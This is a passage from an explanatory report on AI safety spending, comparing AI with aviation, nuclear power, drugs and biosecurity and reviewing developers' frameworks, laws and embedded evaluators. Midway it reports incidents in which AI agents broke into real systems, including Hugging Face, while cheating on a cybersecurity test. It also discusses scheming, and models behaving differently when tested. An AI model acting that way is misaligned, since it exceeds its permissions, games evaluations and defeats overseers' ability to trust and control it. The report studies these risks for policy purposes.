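If the computing power for safety research comes from what customers use, capabilities arrive on schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, every advance arrives later. Safety knowledge then has more time to grow before each advance, but people are exposed to existing models for longer. Customers also wait longer for better models, and for the computing power that becomes available when capability research ends.

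The better source depends mainly on how much of that freed computing power customers could use. If they could use more than about 64% of the total after the 18 months, customers would lose a lot from a late finish, so it is better to take computing power from them now. If they could use less, some should also come from capability research.

Within Gan's limit of about two months of lost service, raising safety research from 5% to a steady 14.8% of computing power, all taken from serving customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Starting safety research at over a third of computing power and returning it to 5% about halfway through lowers the chance to 51%. What is learned early protects against more of the danger still to come, and customers lose less service because there is less computing power to serve them with at that stage.

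If the risk starts at 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. In both cases the extra research roughly halves the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks, although the drop looks much smaller here.

These results describe one scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%. That choice largely determines how much the extra research helps, as the assumed effectiveness does in Jones's model. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. If it continues, a fixed split with the same loss of service leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99%.

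The advice about where to take computing power for safety is also fragile. If capability research starts with more than about 64% of computing power, slowing it a little causes so little delay that it should contribute no matter how much customers can use. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, though this includes free users. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025, so the right answer may differ between companies.

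A result that should be more useful to a regulator is that a fixed split chosen in advance did at most 0.15 percentage points worse than one chosen with full knowledge of how productive safety research was. This held across ten versions of the model in which safety work did not also improve capabilities. Uncertainty about effectiveness makes it hard to decide how much to sacrifice, but in these versions it hardly affects how to use a sacrifice of a given size. When safety work did improve capabilities, not knowing this in advance could worsen the outcome by almost six percentage points.

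### Whether richer societies should spend more

An older group of models takes a much longer view and asks how safety spending should change as a society grows richer. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, published in a journal in 2016, compares research to Russian roulette. Each new idea raises consumption by a fraction g but has a small chance π of causing a disaster that kills everyone. Research is worth continuing as long as

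g > π / (1 − π) × (value of life ÷ consumption)

Suppose an idea raises consumption by 2% but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. People should take the gamble only while a period of life is worth less than about 20 times what they consume during that period.

Whether people ever choose to stop the research depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If γ is below 1, the value of life rises in step with consumption, and research can go on forever. If γ is 1 or more, life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. For example, if γ is 2 and life is worth four times consumption today, people would stop once they were about four times as rich.

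In a fuller version of the model, researchers can also work on ideas that save lives. A rich society then moves people into that work, so consumption grows more slowly than it could.

There is some evidence of such a shift. Health's share of US research and development spending rose from around 7% in 1960 to more than 25% in 2006, according to the NBER's *Research Summary* (2013). *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points to the growth of research on alternative energy as another sign. But people who pay for medical research expect to benefit from it themselves, whereas the benefits of AI safety are shared. The trend in health research is therefore weak evidence that wealth alone will lead anyone to pay for AI safety.

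*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) treats consumption as a source of danger. The yearly risk of catastrophe is proportional to C^ε / H^β, where C is total consumption and H is total spending on safety. Doubling both multiplies the risk by 2^(ε − β), so when ε is larger than β, a society that always spends the same share on safety becomes more dangerous as it grows. If the difference is moderate, people eventually become rich enough to raise that share, and the risk rises and then falls. If the difference is too large, catastrophe may be unavoidable.

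A later paper with the same title, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), simulates this path. The yearly risk is about 0.1% today and starts to fall in about 25 years. In the long run, technology would allow consumption to grow by 2% a year, but people give up so much for safety that it grows by only 0.8%. Humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. The simulation is not a guide to today's budget, because people in it spend nothing on safety until the risk peaks. The authors call this potentially unappealing and attribute it to the simple formula they chose.

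Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that faster growth usually makes survival more likely. If today's technology is already dangerous, stopping growth leaves people facing the same danger every year, while growth lets them afford safety sooner. In the simulation, jumping ahead ten years raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. In the December 2025 version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), they conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may be high.

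One commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* objected that speeding up technology would fail if the risk peaked high enough. In the model, the height of the peak doesn't change the conclusion, because society has to pass through it at some point. But speeding up is dangerous if safety depends on the passage of time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety improves on a fixed schedule while technology accelerates, and the chance of survival falls to zero. AI may be like this if safety researchers need years to understand each new kind of model.

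The models also assume that someone chooses safety spending for the whole of society. Wealth makes people more willing to pay for safety, but Carl Shulman, commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, pointed out that even rich countries may build dangerous technology because they fear falling behind a rival. AI companies have a similar motive, as the race models show.

Gan recommends giving safety research its largest share early on, while the growth models suggest the opposite. Gan assumes the danger lasts only 18 months, so knowledge gained late protects against very little. The growth models cover centuries, which gives people time to get rich before investing heavily in safety. Gan's assumption is more relevant to a developer deciding what to do in the next two years.

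### A third of research budgets, and more time

In a 2024 article in *Science*, Bengio and colleagues called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. This is the best-known target for AI safety spending, but it does not come from an economic model. They argued that safety research was lagging, citing an estimate that only 1–3% of AI papers dealt with safety, and listed unsolved problems, such as how to oversee systems that know more than their overseers and how to see why a model behaves as it does.

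A third of research computing would be more than five times the share that Anthropic reported for its safety work in July 2026. For the five leading developers together, it would cost very roughly $11 billion to $22 billion a year. The best amount is higher than that in every row of the effectiveness table except the first, so a third is not excessive if safety research works reasonably well. In Gan's scenario, the steady split gives safety 23% of research computing, and the split that favours early work starts at over 40%.

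Several proposals from 2026 would slow frontier development so that safety research could catch up. The AI Futures Project wants minimum shares of computing power for customers and for safety research that outsiders can check. It also wants limits on which models companies may use for their own research, and a ceiling on the risk in any month. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that the time gained should be used for safety research. The reasoning is that some of this research takes time regardless of funding.

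The main drawback of delay is that a rival may catch up. The AI Futures Project's example assumes this would take about a year, so Gan allows no more than 12 months of delay. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), studies when a regulator can promise to limit both risk and delay. These limits conflict if safety research moves slowly, because keeping the risk low enough may then take longer than the rival needs to catch up.

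In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord that commits them to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models and to let independent auditors assess their controls. The accord does not require them to devote any particular amount of computing power to safety.

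## Which lessons from the four histories carry over to AI

AI safety resembles each of the four older fields in some way. AI developers pay for most of the safety work, as drug companies do, but in the worst case everyone would bear the loss, as in a pandemic. The biggest difference is that AI's hazards can change within months.

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Pharmaceuticals | Biosecurity | AI |
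|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for safety | Airlines, manufacturers and, through taxes, passengers | Operators, then their customers | Drug companies, then patients and insurers | Mostly governments | Mostly developers, with some donors and governments |
| When someone checks it | Before a design enters service, then continuously | Before a plant operates, then continuously | Before human trials and before sale, less afterwards | When a laboratory takes federal money or handles listed pathogens | Mostly before release, by the developer |
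| What triggers more spending | Crashes | New rules, often after accidents | Laws passed after disasters | Attacks and outbreaks | New capabilities, incidents and public pressure |
| Who bears the loss | Passengers and crew | Operators up to a cap, then the public | Patients | Everyone | Customers for everyday failures, possibly everyone for the worst |
| How fast the hazard changes | Over years | Over decades | Very little once a drug exists | Slowly with technology, suddenly with a new pathogen | Within months |
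| Spending | $22.2 billion (FAA budget, 2026) | No total | $173 million per approved drug, excluding failures | $5.9 billion (US civilian biodefence, 2013) | $1.2–6.4 billion (world, 2026, rough) |
| Risk | 1 death per 13.7 million boardings | About 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour | No overall rate | About a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 | No record; median survey estimates of 5% and 10% for extinction |

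The last two rows can't show which field spends too little. The FAA's budget leaves out what airlines spend, the drug figure is per product, and the biodefence figure covers one government, while the AI figure is a guess at worldwide spending. The risk figures are even less comparable. Aviation and nuclear power have counts of deaths, the pandemic figure comes from a model fitted to past epidemics, and the AI figures are opinions about something that has never happened.

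### Learning from accidents

Aviation could learn from crashes because they were fairly frequent, the industry survived them, and investigators could usually find the cause. Some AI failures meet the same conditions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI responded much as an airline might after a near miss. It isolated risky work from the internet and built monitoring that should raise an alert within 30 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

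The disclosure also led to others, including Anthropic's report that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If that count is even roughly right, there are many incidents to learn from.

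The investigation was weaker than a crash investigation. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit spent two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). The NTSB can spend a year or more on a crash, and it doesn't need the airline's invitation to investigate.

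Some AI harms are hard to attribute. A developer's logs may show exactly what a model did inside the company, but if someone uses a model to help make a pathogen, investigators may never learn that AI was involved. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also includes discrimination and misinformation among the severe risks. These harms can build up across many systems without any single event to investigate.

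After a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody could apply the lesson. Less extreme accidents could still be very expensive. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, misaligned agents might build lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

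The lessons of an AI accident, even a well-understood one, may stay useful for less time than those of an airliner crash. An airliner type flies for decades, so a fix to its design protects millions of later flights. Developers may replace an AI model within a year, and a fix to the old model then helps only if the new one would have failed in the same way.

### Proof before release

In nuclear power, food, drugs and aviation, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies must show that their products meet that standard. Özcan points out in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that AI companies mostly govern themselves. A government could not simply copy drug regulation, though, because AI has no equivalent of the randomised trial that both regulators and companies accept.

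Evaluations are best at showing that a model can do something dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concluded that the company's Astra model could, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems. Showing that a model won't do harm is much harder. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that results reveal little about behaviour outside the tested settings (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Testers may also miss an ability because they didn't try hard enough to bring it out.

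Suppose an agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a serious failure. If those tasks were a random sample of its future work, one could be 95% confident that it would fail seriously on fewer than about 3 in 10,000. An agent that did a million tasks a day could still have almost 300 serious failures a day. The test tasks are also not a random sample, because nobody knows in advance what customers and attackers will ask for. And a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

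The methods are also immature. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute said that many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' wishes, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions. Researchers who run such tests reply that an extreme scenario can reveal what a model is capable of, even if it doesn't show how likely the behaviour is (Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*). In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like (Anthropic 2026).

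Approval before sale would also come too late for some risks. A pill in a company's laboratory can't hurt the public, but the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the most capable agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, whether or not a release was planned. For these risks, biosafety levels are a closer precedent than drug approval because they apply before the dangerous work starts.

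### Graded requirements and developers' frameworks

Graded requirements have already carried over to AI as safety frameworks that developers write for themselves. Anthropic published the first in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define when a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. Most frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, which Raman and colleagues consider an imperfect proxy for risk. For example, the same ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download and modify.

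Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force in its current version since July, has four main thresholds:

| What AI systems can do | What Anthropic plans to do | What it thinks every frontier developer should show |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep its misuse filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are | Neither users nor thieves become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
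| Replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses | The same, even for well-funded teams |
| Sabotage important work that people rely on them to do | Report on the models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring | The systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Log and analyse all critical AI development, and research much stronger security | Protections hold against governments, insiders and the AI itself |

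The middle column lists what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet the last column's standards on its own. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments".

Anthropic promised more in earlier versions of its safety policy. In 2023 it committed to defining its fourth safety level before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections without having published the detailed warning tests for the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had changed the system in 2024 and had defined capability thresholds for the fourth level. Also in May 2025, it narrowed its third-level security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

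The largest retreat came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*), which is what the race models would predict. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits the company for admitting the change but argues that it broke promises people had relied on, and so made future agreements harder. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

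Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic did slow down. It postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and planned to move more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A company can therefore increase its safety investment without a binding promise, but outsiders have no assurance that it will do so again.

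OpenAI's framework also affects what the company spends. After early tests suggested that Astra might reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity, OpenAI paused any work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company is also rewriting the framework just as its models reach the thresholds. The new version may well be stricter, but leaving that decision to OpenAI is a weakness. An AI developer can both underrate a risk and change the standard for judging it, whereas Boeing could underrate the severity of a failure in the 737 MAX but could not change the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures.

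### Liability and insurance

Liability works best when a court can put a figure on the loss and insurers can estimate how often it will happen. A chatbot's bad legal advice or a break-in at another company could meet both conditions, but a catastrophe caused by AI meets neither, because there are no past claims. If insurers' estimates of the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident range from 0.01% to 1%, the fair annual premium ranges from $10 million to $1 billion.

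Nuclear insurers had a similar problem in 1957, which led to the Price-Anderson Act. For AI, insurers would also need to know whether a developer's safeguards exist and work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that independent audits could provide this information. It also calls on governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and to require frontier developers that sell to the government to have explicit cover for those risks.

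Amodei wants any new federal law to leave civil liability in place, so that a company that followed the AI rules but was still careless would have to pay for the harm it caused. This would give developers a reason to deal with dangers the rules miss, at least up to the amount they could pay.

### AI law beside early aviation and drug law

Voluntary frameworks have begun to turn into legal duties:

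| Law | When it applies | What large developers have to spend on |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Documentation and, for the most powerful models, testing, risk reduction, cybersecurity and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers |
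| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yearly independent audits |

The California and New York laws mostly make companies spend money on writing, testing and reporting. They don't set a minimum amount of safety research or a maximum level of risk, so a company could comply by publishing a modest framework and following it. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing every half hour in the first half of 2026. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which gives the company a much stronger financial reason to comply.

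Among drug laws, the two state laws most resemble the US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, which banned false labels but did not require companies to test drugs for safety. The European rules are closer to the 1938 law that followed. They require developers to assess risks and let officials restrict or withdraw a model, but unlike the 1938 law, they impose no waiting period before release. No AI rule in force resembles the 1962 requirement to get approval before selling a drug.

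Aviation was regulated more strictly at a similar age, although AI regulation began sooner. In 1926, 12 years after the first scheduled airline flight, Congress required the federal government to license pilots and inspect aircraft. Manufacturers and airlines supported this because they thought fear of crashes was keeping passengers away. The first European duties for general-purpose AI models came less than three years after ChatGPT's release.

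Amodei's proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) would move US law closer to the later drug laws. He calls for risk assessments before companies train new frontier models or use them internally, and for authorities that can block unsafe ones. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, a delay similar to the one in the 1938 drug law. Critics want stronger measures, and two of them, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

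### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The six can't see customer data, legally protected information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to these in public (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

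Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs permission to publish. Anthropic will pay for the work of Faculty, which is part of Accenture, a consulting firm that already has a joint business with Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they review. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Their combined investment would average at least $400 million a year, which would add substantially to worldwide spending on AI safety if most of it funds work that would not have happened anyway.

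OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November, on narrower terms. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the work but notes that Sam Altman promised employee-level access in September, and that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

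Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps resident inspectors at US reactors. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors work for the government and can't be sent away by the company, whereas AI evaluators are there because the developer invited them. These evaluators are still more independent than the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX for the FAA.

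Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. In January 2026 the industry's best practice reached only the first. The second requires more inside information and covers the whole company, and METR's access at Anthropic seems closer to this level. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that for AI.

### The case against the analogies

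*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. These works point to several differences that limit the comparison: software is harder to track than uranium, AI changes faster, private companies lead its development, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many of the works concern weapons and treaties, which have little to do with how much a company spends on safety. Those on domestic safety rules are mostly optimistic that governments can adapt proven methods.

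Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where it fails, because it can show what not to do. Two of the reviewed works bear directly on safety investment. Ord studied how Soviet spies got around the secrecy of the atomic bomb project, and concluded that an AI developer should not leave safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system. Rivals would be close behind, leaving little time for it. In a model of technology races, Stafford and colleagues found that safety investment can increase risk if it encourages developers to use immature systems sooner. The basic model of safety spending omits this effect because it treats the amount of dangerous activity as fixed.

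Some opponents of AI regulation cite the history of nuclear power as a warning against too much safety. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen calls the failure to build nuclear power on a large scale perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime, and argues that slowing AI will also cause deaths. The history partly supports this argument, because changing rules made US reactors much more expensive and utilities burned coal instead. Late changes should cost less in AI, because developers can usually add a safeguard to software without rebuilding anything physical. But strict rules in one country could shift customers to less careful developers elsewhere, much as the cost of reactors shifted utilities to coal.

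Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue nearly the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think the first attempt to control a superintelligent AI has to succeed, because if it failed, nobody would survive to try again. Aviation would then be a dangerous example to follow, since it became safe by learning from decades of fatal crashes. Developers can still learn from weaker AIs, but they can't be sure in advance that the lessons will hold for much stronger ones.

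In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argues for a middle course between slow research and premature rules. Rigorous risk management of the kind used in older industries could take decades to develop for AI, so he thinks companies should meanwhile adopt rough safety commitments and keep revising them. This makes sense for failures that companies can survive and correct. It also lets them revise a commitment when it becomes expensive, and Karnofsky later supported Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.
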